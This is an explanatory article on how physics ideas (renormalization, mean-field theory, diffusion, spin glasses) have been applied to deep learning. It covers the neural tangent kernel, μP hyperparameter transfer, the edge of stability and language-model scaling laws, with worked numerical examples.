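In a restricted Boltzmann machine with energy E(v, h), the probability of a state h of the hidden units is proportional to Σᵥ e^(−E(v, h)). If we choose T = H − E, the renormalization sum Σᵥ e^(T − H) is identical to this one, so the hidden units correspond to the coarse spins. The renormalization step is exact if e^T, summed over h, equals 1 for every v. This is also the condition for the machine to reproduce the magnet's probabilities exactly.

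Mehta and Schwab then trained a stack of these machines, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on simulated states of a 40-by-40 Ising magnet. Many hidden units came to depend on compact blocks of neighbouring spins, much as in a coarse-graining a physicist would choose, although the researchers had not specified which spins were neighbours.

In 2016 Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, later joined by David Rolnick, disputed the mapping. They argued that renormalization means choosing to keep the features that matter at large scales, while a machine that learns only to reproduce its data is not trained to select them. They also offered a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta replied that the objection rested on a misreading of Kadanoff's procedure and that the counterexample was compatible with their mapping.

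The algebra is correct, but it covers so many cases that it predicts little. Suppose a coin flip sets each coarse spin, independently of the magnet. The coupling function then satisfies the condition for an exact step, yet the coarse spins contain no information about the magnet. The mapping therefore doesn't imply that training will find a useful coarse description.

In 2018, Satoshi Iso, Shotaro Shiba and Sumito Yokoo trained restricted Boltzmann machines on Ising states from a range of temperatures. They then passed states through the machine repeatedly and estimated the temperature of the output. The states moved towards the critical temperature, whereas renormalization moves a magnet that starts slightly away from that temperature further away with each step. In the same year, Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel trained networks to keep the information that a block of spins carries about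 distant parts of the magnet, and these networks found the variables physicists use. This supports Lin and Tegmark's point, because the researchers had to supply the goal.

Renormalization has since been more productive as a mathematical tool than as a description of layers. Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better* describes work on ridge regression published in 2026 by Alexander Atanasov, Jacob Zavatone-Veth and Cengiz Pehlevan at Harvard. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the inputs to data while penalising large weights, and a setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. The researchers show that random fluctuations in a limited set of examples act like a change in λ, so a calculation that assumes unlimited data gives the right answer for the limited set once a "renormalized" value κ replaces λ.

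In the simplest case, there are D independent inputs of equal variance 1 and P examples, and κ follows from

λ = κ × [1 − (D/P) / (1 + κ)]

With 200 inputs, 100 examples and no penalty, κ is 1. With unlimited data, a penalty of 1 would shrink every weight to half its true value. We can check the halving directly. The smallest weights that exactly fit 100 examples capture only 100 of the 200 directions, so on average they recover half of each true weight. A shortage of data thus acts as a penalty even when none is set, which helps explain why a model with more weights than examples needn't overfit badly. However, ridge regression has no layers and learns no features. Atanasov compares deep learning today to astronomy after Kepler, which had laws of planetary motion but no theory of gravity.

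### Signals passing through random layers

Before training, a deep network is a stack of random layers. If signals die out or blow up as they pass through the layers, gradient descent gets little useful information. In 2016 Ben Poole and colleagues calculated how signals change from layer to layer, using the same kind of mean-field theory that Sompolinsky and others had applied to chaos in recurrent networks. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at each step, whereas each layer of the networks Poole's group studied has its own.

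Suppose each layer has N units, and unit j has total input zⱼ and output φ(zⱼ). The total input to unit i in the next layer is

zᵢ′ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ) + bᵢ

The weights Wᵢⱼ are independent, with mean 0 and variance v/N, and the biases bᵢ have variance c. When we square the sum and average over the weights, the products of different terms average to zero, and N terms of size (v/N) × φ(z)² remain. If q is the mean square of the total inputs in one layer, the value in the next layer is therefore

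q′ = v × (average of φ(z)²) + c

In a wide layer, z follows a bell curve, as in the recurrent network, and its variance is q. The right-hand side therefore depends only on q, so one number is enough to track the size of the signal through the whole network.

ReLU units output zero for the negative half of the bell curve and pass the positive half through unchanged, so the average of φ(z)² is q/2. Without biases, q′ = vq/2. If v = 1.5, each layer multiplies the mean square by 0.75, and after 50 layers about 6 ten-millionths of it remains. If v = 2.5, the mean square grows about 70,000-fold over 50 layers. If v = 2, it stays the same.

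The network must also keep different inputs apart. If the total inputs for two similar images differ by a small amount δ, their outputs differ by about φ′(z) × δ, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square difference by

χ = v × (average of φ′(z)²)

Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights and slopes in the opposite direction, so χ is also the factor by which the mean square gradient changes per layer. With a saturating function such as tanh, the signal settles at a constant size and χ separates two phases. If χ is below 1, differences between inputs fade, the network gives almost the same output for every image, and the gradient vanishes before it reaches the early layers. If χ is above 1, small differences grow until similar images produce unrelated outputs, and the gradient explodes. For tanh without biases, the boundary is at v = 1, which matches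 g = 1 in the recurrent network. For ReLU, χ is v/2, so v = 2 preserves the size of both the signal and the gradient.

Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues used this to predict which networks will train. On the ordered side of the boundary, a difference between inputs shrinks by a factor of e every ξ = 1/|ln χ| layers. In their 2017 experiments on handwritten digits, networks trained up to a depth of about 6ξ, which would be about 57 layers at χ = 0.9 and 600 at χ = 0.99. They also calculated that dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, removes the boundary and so limits how deep a trainable network can be.

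Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published the setting for ReLU, v = 2, in early 2015, before physicists found it. They used a similar calculation of variances, but without phases. They showed that a 30-layer network learned with this setting but made no progress with an earlier rule equivalent to v = 1, which halves the mean square at every layer. Physicists then used mean-field theory to explain why the setting lies on a boundary, estimate how far one can move from it, and extend the calculation to other kinds of unit and layer.

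In 2018, Lechao Xiao and colleagues ran the most extreme test by training a convolutional network with 10,000 layers. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. Networks with hundreds of layers normally rely on shortcut connections that skip layers or on steps that rescale the signals, but this one had neither.

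Setting χ to 1 was not enough at this depth, because it preserves squared lengths only on average. A layer can multiply them by 1.21 in one direction and 0.79 in another and still average 1. If the same directions lined up for 50 layers, the layers together would multiply squared lengths by about 14,000 in the first direction and 0.000008 in the second. Xiao and colleagues therefore started from orthogonal weights, which leave all lengths unchanged. The experiment confirmed that the starting weights can determine whether a very deep network trains, but it didn't show that such depth is useful, and engineers have kept the shortcuts.

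A similar calculation applies to networks with shortcuts, where each block adds its output to a running total. If N blocks each add an independent signal of variance 1, the variance of the total grows by N. For its 2019 language model GPT-2, OpenAI divided the starting weights of these blocks by √N, which keeps the total added variance at 1. All these calculations describe averages over random weights before training starts. Engineers can use them to make a network trainable, but not to predict what it will learn.

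### Generating images by reversing diffusion

Diffusion spreads a drop of ink through a glass of water until the drop is gone. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Eric Weiss, Niru Maheswaranathan and Surya Ganguli proposed to destroy images in the same gradual way and train a network to reverse the process. They took the idea from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, which studies systems that are still changing.

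The noising step needs no training. It changes every pixel x to

√(1 − β) × x + √β × noise

where the noise is a random number with variance 1 and β is small. If the pixels start with variance 1, they keep it, because (1 − β) + β = 1. With β = 0.01, each pixel retains about 0.7% of its original value after 1,000 steps, and the image is practically pure noise.

Reversing one small noising step is much easier than reversing all 1,000 at once. When β is small, the reverse of a step is also a small shift plus bell-shaped noise, so the network only has to learn the shift. It can calculate the shift from its estimate of the clean image. To generate a new image, a program starts from random noise and applies the denoising step repeatedly.

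If an image is a single pixel, equally often +1 or −1, and its noisy value is x = 0.8 × pixel + 0.6 × noise, then the best guess of the pixel is tanh(0.8x/0.36). For x = 0.2 this is 0.42, which only weakly favors +1. As the noise falls, the tanh curve becomes steeper and the best guess moves close to +1 or −1, much as a cooling magnet becomes magnetized in one direction. Giulio Biroli and colleagues showed in 2024 that image generators go through a similar transition, when the class of object in the emerging image becomes fixed.

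The method attracted little attention until 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training. They added a known amount of noise to an image and trained the network to predict that noise, using the squared error as the loss. Their images were competitive with those of the best existing generators, and within two years widely used systems such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion used diffusion models. Generating an image in steps also makes the output easier to control. The 2015 paper showed how to fill in a missing part of a picture by holding the known pixels fixed while generating the rest. Later systems steer each step towards a written description.

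### Predicting individual generated images

It is puzzling that these models produce anything new. For a finite training set, we can write down the best possible denoiser exactly. It outputs a weighted average of the training images, with exponentially more weight on those closest to the noisy image. The formula is nearly the same as in dense associative memories and attention. Running this denoiser to the end almost always recovers a training image. A generator that produces new images must therefore fall short of the best possible denoiser, and Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli asked in 2025 whether it does so in a predictable way.

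Kamb and Ganguli considered two restrictions that convolutional networks impose. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it, and translation symmetry means that the network applies the same rule at every position. They then derived the best denoiser that obeys both. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch at every position in every training image, then averages the central pixels of those patches, giving closer matches more weight. For 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, this means over 50 million comparisons per pixel at every step.

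Different parts of the picture can follow different training images, so the result is a mosaic of patches that fit together locally but never occurred together in the training set. This also explains why image generators sometimes draw the wrong number of fingers or limbs. If the patches in the final steps are too small to contain a whole hand, nothing in the rule constrains the number of fingers.

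Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with trained networks that started from the same random noise. The formula needs only the training images and the patch size at each stage, which they had to estimate from the trained networks. On four sets of small images, the median r² (the share of the variation between pixels that the formula accounts for) was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matching version. It fell to about 0.77 on one of these sets for a network that also used attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other, so locality no longer holds. Many recent generators rely heavily on attention.

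Few results in this field predict a system's individual outputs in addition to its averages. The prediction takes more computation than running the network, so it is useful for explaining where the new images come from. It also requires the full training set, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial systems.

### Which analogies changed designs

Diffusion changed practice the most, although it explains the least about how ordinary networks work. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues designed a system to follow the physics of diffusion, as Hopfield had designed his network around an energy function. They didn't claim that existing networks behave like ink in water. Signal propagation also had practical effects, because it gave engineers a number they could set before training, though He and colleagues reached the most widely used value without using the physics.

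The other two analogies mostly described networks that already worked. The spin-glass mapping encouraged researchers to stop worrying about poor minima in large networks, and the later study of dense clusters led to new training algorithms, but the mapping itself gave engineers nothing to adjust. The renormalization mapping has not produced a widely used design either. In both cases, the physicists matched the form of the equations before checking that the network behaved like the physical system. Experiments later found that training large networks isn't glassy, and that the Boltzmann machine's states move in the opposite direction to those under renormalization.

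## Very wide networks, and settings that carry over from small models to large, from 2018

The calculations for signals in random layers apply only before training. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so averages over them become much harder to calculate. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that this difficulty disappears in very wide networks, where each weight hardly has to change.

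### Why training simplifies as width grows

Suppose a network has one input x, a hidden layer of n units, and the output

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢx)

The weights wᵢ and aᵢ start as independent random numbers with variance 1. The sum of n random terms has a typical size of √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the output's size independent of the width.

If the output is too low by 1, gradient descent changes every weight in the direction that raises the output. The effects of these changes therefore add up in proportion to n instead of √n, so each weight only has to change by about 1/√n. With 10,000 units, each weight changes by about 0.01, from a starting size of about 1.

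Because the weights move so little, a straight-line approximation around their starting values is accurate:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σₚ gₚ(x) × (change in weight p)

Here f₀ is the output before training, and gₚ(x) is the slope of the output with respect to weight p, also before training. Now take one training example x′ with correct answer y′, and let the loss be ½(f(x′) − y′)². A step of gradient descent changes weight p by −η × (f(x′) − y′) × gₚ(x′). Substituting this into the approximation gives the change in the output at any input x:

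Δf(x) = −η × K(x, x′) × (f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = Σₚ gₚ(x) gₚ(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly training on x′ changes the output at x.

For the network above with ReLU units, K(1, 1) is 1 on average. K(1, −1) is 0 because no unit is on for both inputs, so training on x = 1 doesn't affect the output at x = −1. With η = 0.1, the error at x = 1 falls by 10% per step, to about 0.5% of its starting value after 50 steps. K(1, 1) depends on the random weights, but it is an average over units, so the 1/√N rule applies. It typically differs from 1 by 17% with 100 units and by 1.7% with 10,000.

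Jacot and colleagues proved that the same happens in deep networks. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights. It also stays constant during training.

This removes the problem of poor minima without any comparison to a spin glass. The squared error is a complicated function of the weights but a simple bowl-shaped function of the outputs. With a fixed K, training moves down this bowl to zero loss on the training examples, provided K can correct every possible combination of errors. Jacot and colleagues proved that this condition holds for inputs on a sphere and almost any smooth nonlinear function.

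The errors also split into independent patterns, each shrinking as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. At t = 5, a pattern with λ = 1 has shrunk to 0.7% of its starting size, while one with λ = 0.01 is still at 95%. The slow patterns often contain much of the noise in the data, which is a reason to stop training early.

Once K is fixed, training amounts to ridge regression with the slopes gₚ(x) as inputs. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can therefore predict the average error on new data for any rule the network has to learn.

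### Why this limit has no feature learning

The output of each hidden unit also changes by only about 1/√n during training, so in an infinitely wide network each unit responds to an input exactly as it did before training. The network's output changes only because many tiny changes add up.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, pointed out that this is a serious failing in a model of real networks. Engineers often train a network on one large task, then replace its last layer and train the new one for another task. This only helps if the hidden layers have learned something from the first task. In the kernel limit that Jacot and colleagues studied, the hidden layers are still random after training, so the first round doesn't help. Yang and Hu demonstrated this with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In the kernel limit,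 the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random, whereas networks that learn features separated the cities from the states.

A different scaling avoids the problem. Replace 1/√n with 1/n in the formula for the output and multiply the learning rate by n:

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢx), with learning rate ηn

The slope with respect to aᵢ is now φ(wᵢx)/n, so one step changes aᵢ by η × error × φ(wᵢx). The width cancels out, so the changes in each weight and in each hidden unit's output don't shrink as the network grows. The network's output starts close to zero, at about 0.01 for 10,000 units, but the first step can change it substantially.

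In 2018, several groups analysed this limit for networks with one hidden layer. The result is a mean-field theory, because the other units affect each unit only through the error, which depends on an average over all of them. The unknown is the distribution of weights across the hidden layer, whereas for a magnet it was the single number m.

In 2019 Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues called the first kind of training "lazy" and showed that it can also occur in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated one of their experiments, in which a student network with 200 hidden units learns from a teacher with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Engineers can therefore partly control whether a network learns features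 by scaling its output. Lazy networks tend to need more examples, because they can't adapt their hidden units to the structure of the task.

Yang and Hu studied a broad class of networks and considered every way of scaling the output, the starting weights and the learning rate by powers of the width. Some choices make the signals grow without bound as the width increases, and others prevent training from changing the network's output. Yang and Hu proved that each of the remaining choices gives either feature learning or a fixed kernel, but never both. The standard settings in common software give a fixed kernel once the learning rate is small enough to be stable. Real networks with those settings may still learn features, because the proof concerns infinite width and a fixed number of training steps.

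### The maximal update parameterization

The 1/n limit suggested a design rule for deep networks. Yang and Hu proposed scaling each layer so that its updates have as large an effect as possible without diverging as the width increases. They called this the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, whatever the gradient's size. A hidden unit receives n inputs, and the changes to its n weights mostly push its total input in the same direction. One step therefore changes the total by about η × n times the size of a typical input. To keep this change constant as n grows, η must be proportional to 1/n.

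Suppose a learning rate of 0.004 works best at width 256. The product of learning rate and width, η × n, is then about 1. In a network 16 times as wide, with width 4,096, the same rate would change each unit's total input by 16 times as much, and training would probably fail. Dividing the rate by 16 gives 0.00025 and brings the product back to about 1.

However, it would be a mistake to divide every learning rate by 16. The first layer of a language model looks up an embedding for each token in a table, without summing over the width, so its rate should stay the same. μP also starts the output weights at smaller values:

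| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for embeddings | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Learning rate for hidden weights | 0.004 | 0.00025 |
| Learning rate for output weights | 0.004 | 0.00025 |
| Starting variance of hidden weights | 1/256 | 1/4,096 |
| Starting variance of output weights | 1/256 | 1/65,536 |

μP also changes the attention step. The usual formula divides the dot product of a query and a key, each of length d, by √d, which is correct if they are independent. Training makes them correlated, so their dot product grows in proportion to d, and μP divides by d instead.

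*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, μP is the only stable scaling of this kind in which every layer keeps learning features as the width grows. The proof covers transformers and optimizers such as Adam.

### Tuning a large model through a small one

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Finding good ones usually takes many training runs, which is too expensive for the largest models. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues proposed tuning a small model under μP and copying its settings to the large one.

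Without μP, settings copied from a small model fail on a larger one. In a small image-recognition network, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under standard settings, but stayed nearly the same under μP. Yang and colleagues also tested a translation model with 40 million weights. With the same amount of computing, they could try five settings on the full model or 64 on a copy a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median score for translation quality was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with the small copy. The difference was larger for unlucky searches, with lower quartiles of 33.62 and 35.27. When they copied settings without μP, training diverged.

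Their largest test used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They tuned the settings on a proxy of width 256 with about 40 million weights, and this tuning used 7% as much computing as training the large model. The large model then reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and performed about as well as OpenAI's model of twice the size.

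The researchers acknowledged that this comparison was flawed. They had mistakenly given the rerun a different type of attention, and they trained the μP model with more precise arithmetic because it kept diverging otherwise. These differences may explain some of the improvement. Still, the test showed that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work well, which matters more in practice than the exact gain.

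The result is also puzzling, because the large model still performs better than the small one, so the small model can't be close to the infinite-width limit. The best learning rate must therefore settle at a much smaller width than the loss does. Yang and colleagues compared the best learning rate to a macroscopic variable in physics and the network's function to a microscopic detail, but they couldn't explain why the learning rate converges faster as width grows.

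### Tests and doubts since 2025

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, turned this difference in speed into something measurable. Suppose the remaining loss that extra width could remove shrinks as n^(−α), and the best learning rate approaches its limit as n^(−β). The cost of a slightly wrong learning rate grows with the square of the miss, so it shrinks as n^(−2β), times a factor n^γ if the loss becomes more sensitive to the learning rate. Relative to the loss still to be gained, the cost therefore changes as n^κ, with

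κ = α − 2β + γ

Copying settings from a small model to a larger one becomes safer as width grows if κ is negative. In one set of μP runs κ was −2.64, so each doubling of the width cut the relative penalty for copying to about a sixth.

Kalra and Barkeshli also argue that the theory behind μP doesn't apply to real training. It assumes that the number of steps and the dataset stay fixed as the width goes to infinity, but real runs take far more steps than a layer has units, and engineers usually increase the data along with the model. The theory also assumes that weight changes line up fully with the signals they act on, which never happens in practice.

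To find out why μP works anyway, the two researchers tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate it from standard settings. Nearly all the benefit came from the higher learning rate for the embeddings. Adding only that change to the standard settings made them transfer about as well as μP, and removing it from μP brought the instabilities back. Their standard settings already divided every learning rate by the width, so the result doesn't cast doubt on the rule for hidden layers. It also fits the warning in *Tensor Programs V* that lowering a single global learning rate would leave the embeddings of a wide model almost untrained.

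Another doubt concerns weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large. The usual version of Adam with weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. μP lowers η in wide models, which weakens the decay as a side effect. With λ = 0.1, the old values of the hidden weights in the earlier example would fade over about 2,500 steps at width 256, but over 40,000 steps at width 4,096. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) tested this on language models with up to a billion weights. Learning rates transferred well only when the decay didn't depend on the learning rate, and they transferred worse with the usual version than with no decay. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites evidence that μP helps mainly early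 in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay.

Depth needs its own scaling rule. GPT-2 used a factor of 1/√L for a network of L blocks, which suits block outputs that are independent, as they are at the start of training. Training makes the blocks' changes correlated, so they can add up in proportion to L. This suggests a factor of 1/L, which a 2025 method called CompleteP uses. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives CompleteP's rules for depth and weight decay in a new way, and extends μP to a form of attention in which several queries share the same keys and values. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether the 1/L or the 1/√L limit is more important to study.

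*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) uses a variant of CompleteP to carry settings across width, depth and batch size (the number of examples per training step). But it finds that the best settings change with the length of training and need a separate correction. Small tests in *Tensor Programs V* had been more encouraging about carrying settings across training lengths. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that Lingle's extensive experiments confirmed that μP works, but also found that the results depend on details of the network's design.

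The mathematics is still well behind the practice. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths, which covers only networks without nonlinear functions. The paper also cites an analysis by Noci and colleagues, which found that under μP the curvature of the loss stays very similar across widths. This may partly explain the transfer, because curvature limits how large a learning rate can be.

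### The edge of stability

Suppose the loss for a single weight is ½λw², where λ is the curvature. The slope is λw, so a step of gradient descent changes w to

(1 − ηλ) × w

The weight w shrinks towards the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be less than 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At λ = 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w changes sign each time but shrinks towards zero. At λ = 250, the factor is −1.5, and after ten steps w is 58 times as large.

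A network's curvature differs from one direction to another, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. According to this calculation, engineers should keep the sharpness safely below 2/η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues studied full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training examples. But in several kinds of image-recognition network, they found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. At a learning rate of 0.01 it levelled off near 200, and at 0.005 it would level off near 400. They called this regime the edge of stability. The loss went up and down over short periods but continued to fall over longer ones.

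Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why the weights don't diverge. A simple model of the loss is a valley whose walls get steeper along its length. If u is the position along the valley and w the distance from its floor, the loss is ½λ(u)w², where λ is the sharpness. Once λ exceeds 2/η, gradient descent makes w jump from wall to wall in growing steps. But the loss also has a slope along the valley, equal to ½w² × (slope of λ), so gradient descent moves u towards the part where the walls are less steep. This push gets stronger as the jumps grow, until the sharpness falls below 2/η. The jumps then shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

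Cohen and others used this in 2025 to describe whole training runs. They replaced the rapid jumps with their average effect, which acts as a penalty on curvature, and obtained a smooth path through the space of weights. Simon and colleagues report that these averaged paths closely matched the training of realistic networks under several full-batch optimizers. Physicists treat heat similarly, using the average energy of the jiggling instead of tracking individual movements.

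Under these conditions the learning rate controls a collective quantity, since halving it doubles the sharpness at which training levels off. The benefit of this control is less clear. Many researchers expect flatter solutions to do better on new data, but Huang and Deng point out that the usual measures of flatness can mislead. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights coming into a unit and halving those going out changes the curvature without changing the function the network computes. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. The theory of averaged paths also doesn't yet fully cover ordinary training, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

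### A fractal boundary between success and failure

The condition λ < 2/η cleanly separates learning rates that work from those that fail, but only because the curvature of that simple loss is constant. In a real network, a large step can land in a flatter region, where training recovers, or a steeper one, where it diverges.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had worked on the first diffusion models, mapped this boundary in 2024 in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*. He used very small networks with one hidden layer and gave each of the two layers of weights its own learning rate. For every pair of rates on a fine grid, he trained the network and recorded whether it converged or diverged. He then zoomed in on part of the boundary and repeated the experiment. He kept finding new detail across more than ten powers of ten in scale, and found the same pattern when he changed the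 nonlinear function or the way he trained the network.

The pictures resemble the Mandelbrot set because both come from repeating the same step many times. The Mandelbrot set is drawn by repeatedly applying a simple formula and checking whether the result stays bounded, while gradient descent repeats an update to the network. Near the boundary, a change in the tenth digit of a learning rate can determine whether training succeeds, so no practical theory could predict the outcome of a single run there.

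μP can still work because it only has to predict roughly which learning rates are good. Far from the boundary, small changes in the learning rate make little difference. But engineers often work near the boundary, because larger learning rates tend to speed up training until they get so large that it fails. Kalra and Barkeshli describe the same asymmetry in language models, where the loss rises gently below the best learning rate and sharply above it. Sohl-Dickstein's networks were tiny, and his result doesn't show how wide the unpredictable region is in a large model.

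### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues see such results as the start of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics, and give five lines of evidence for this view. Jacot and Cohen are among the 14 authors, so the case relies partly on its authors' own work.

1. **Some simplified networks can be solved exactly.** Besides the linearized network, the main example is a deep network without nonlinear functions. It learns the strongest patterns in the data first. If two weights u and v start very small and their product has to reach a target s, it grows at a rate proportional to s, so a pattern of strength 3 appears about three times as early as one of strength 1.
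2. **Limits such as infinite width reveal basic behaviour.** The distinction between lazy training and feature learning came from this work, and it also holds in finite networks.
3. **Simple laws describe some large-scale quantities.** The edge of stability is one example, and the relation between a model's loss and its size is another.
4. **Theory can separate the effects of different hyperparameters.** μP does this for width and learning rate. A similar rule for ordinary gradient descent is that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves the path of training nearly unchanged.
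5. **Different networks often learn similar things.** For example, the internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this finding depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

The evidence varies in strength. Work on hyperparameters has produced rules that engineers can use on large models, but the exact solutions apply to networks nobody would deploy.

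Much of this work assumes what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. A finer grid gives a better forecast but takes more computation. If the hypothesis is right, finite size should generally make a network worse, and its only benefits should be savings in money, data or time. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

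*Tensor Programs V* contains some evidence in favour. In a four-layer language model with widths from 256 to 32,768, wider versions matched or beat narrower ones throughout training, apart from one brief period, but the researchers ran each width only once. The proposed test is also hard to carry out, because a critic would have to rule out every other way of getting the same benefit. It also matters which infinite network the finite one is meant to approximate. Simon and colleagues note that an infinitely wide network with a fixed dataset can fit its data perfectly, so this limit can't explain how the loss depends on size. They expect theorists will have to let the model and the data grow together, as Barbier and colleagues did for their teacher and student networks.

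Simon and colleagues also answer sceptics, including those who object that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without success. They reply that many of the phenomena worth explaining appeared only with recent large models, that far more researchers now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades. These points are a reason to continue, but they aren't evidence that a theory exists.

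Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are too simple for us to learn about language models from them. Simon and colleagues agree that a complete theory of language models is a long way off, but argue that partial theories are already useful. μP supports their argument, since engineers can use it to choose a learning rate without understanding what the model will learn. But experiments on embeddings and weight decay suggest that μP works for reasons the original theory didn't identify, which gives the sceptics some support.

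Finally, some sceptics expect AI to understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues think human experts working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, but they don't argue for this in detail. Their stronger reply is that people will need to oversee AI systems unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can read would help with this oversight.

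## Extrapolating the loss of large models, from 2020

Engineers can use μP to choose a learning rate for a large model, but not to predict how good the model will be. For that, they train a series of smaller models, fit a formula called a scaling law to their losses, and extend it to the size they plan to build. Scaling laws are the strongest evidence so far that the average performance of very large learning systems is predictable.

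The most widely used formula gives the final loss of a language model as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.35, halving A/N^α takes about seven times as many weights.

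### From 250 million weights to 70 billion

The research group Epoch AI estimated the five constants from 240 training runs that DeepMind had published in 2022. As Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) report in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the result was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose we have trained a model with 250 million weights on 5 billion tokens, and want to predict the loss of one with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both numbers are 280 times larger. This divides the size term by 280^0.3478, or about 7.1, and the data term by 280^0.3658, or about 7.9.

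| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, N | 250 million | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 5 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.5784 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.5906 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss, L | 2.9862 | 1.9739 |

The perplexity falls from about 20 to 7.2, and further scaling could not bring it below 6.2. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs 78,400 times as much computation as the smaller one. The larger model is also well outside the range of the data, since the runs used to fit the formula had at most about 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens.

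The same formula can be used to divide a fixed amount of computing between size and data. If we raise N by 1% and lower D by 1%, the size term falls by α% and the data term rises by β%. The loss is therefore lowest when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For the larger model these products are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so its 20 tokens per weight are close to ideal. But the constants apply only to one kind of text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which the best number of tokens per weight was lower for higher-quality data.

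### Why the first two laws disagreed

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They found that the loss fell as a power law in model size, data or computing, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. For model size the exponent was 0.076, so doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5%. They advised using most extra computing to train larger models. With ten times the computing, a model should have about 5.4 times as many weights but be trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

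In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that weights and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing. They tested this by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model in the table. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights and used about the same amount of computing. By this standard, engineers who had followed Kaplan's advice had trained their models on far too little text. For example, GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

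Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, credit Tomer Porian and others with tracing the disagreement to differences in method, including whether to count the embeddings as weights, how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune hyperparameters separately for each model size. These choices mostly affect small models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model of width 256 has 12.8 million embedding weights and about 3 million weights in four ordinary layers. At width 4,096 with 32 layers, the embeddings make up about 3% of the total. Counting the embeddings therefore moves small models much farther along the graph than large ones, which changes the slope of the line through them.

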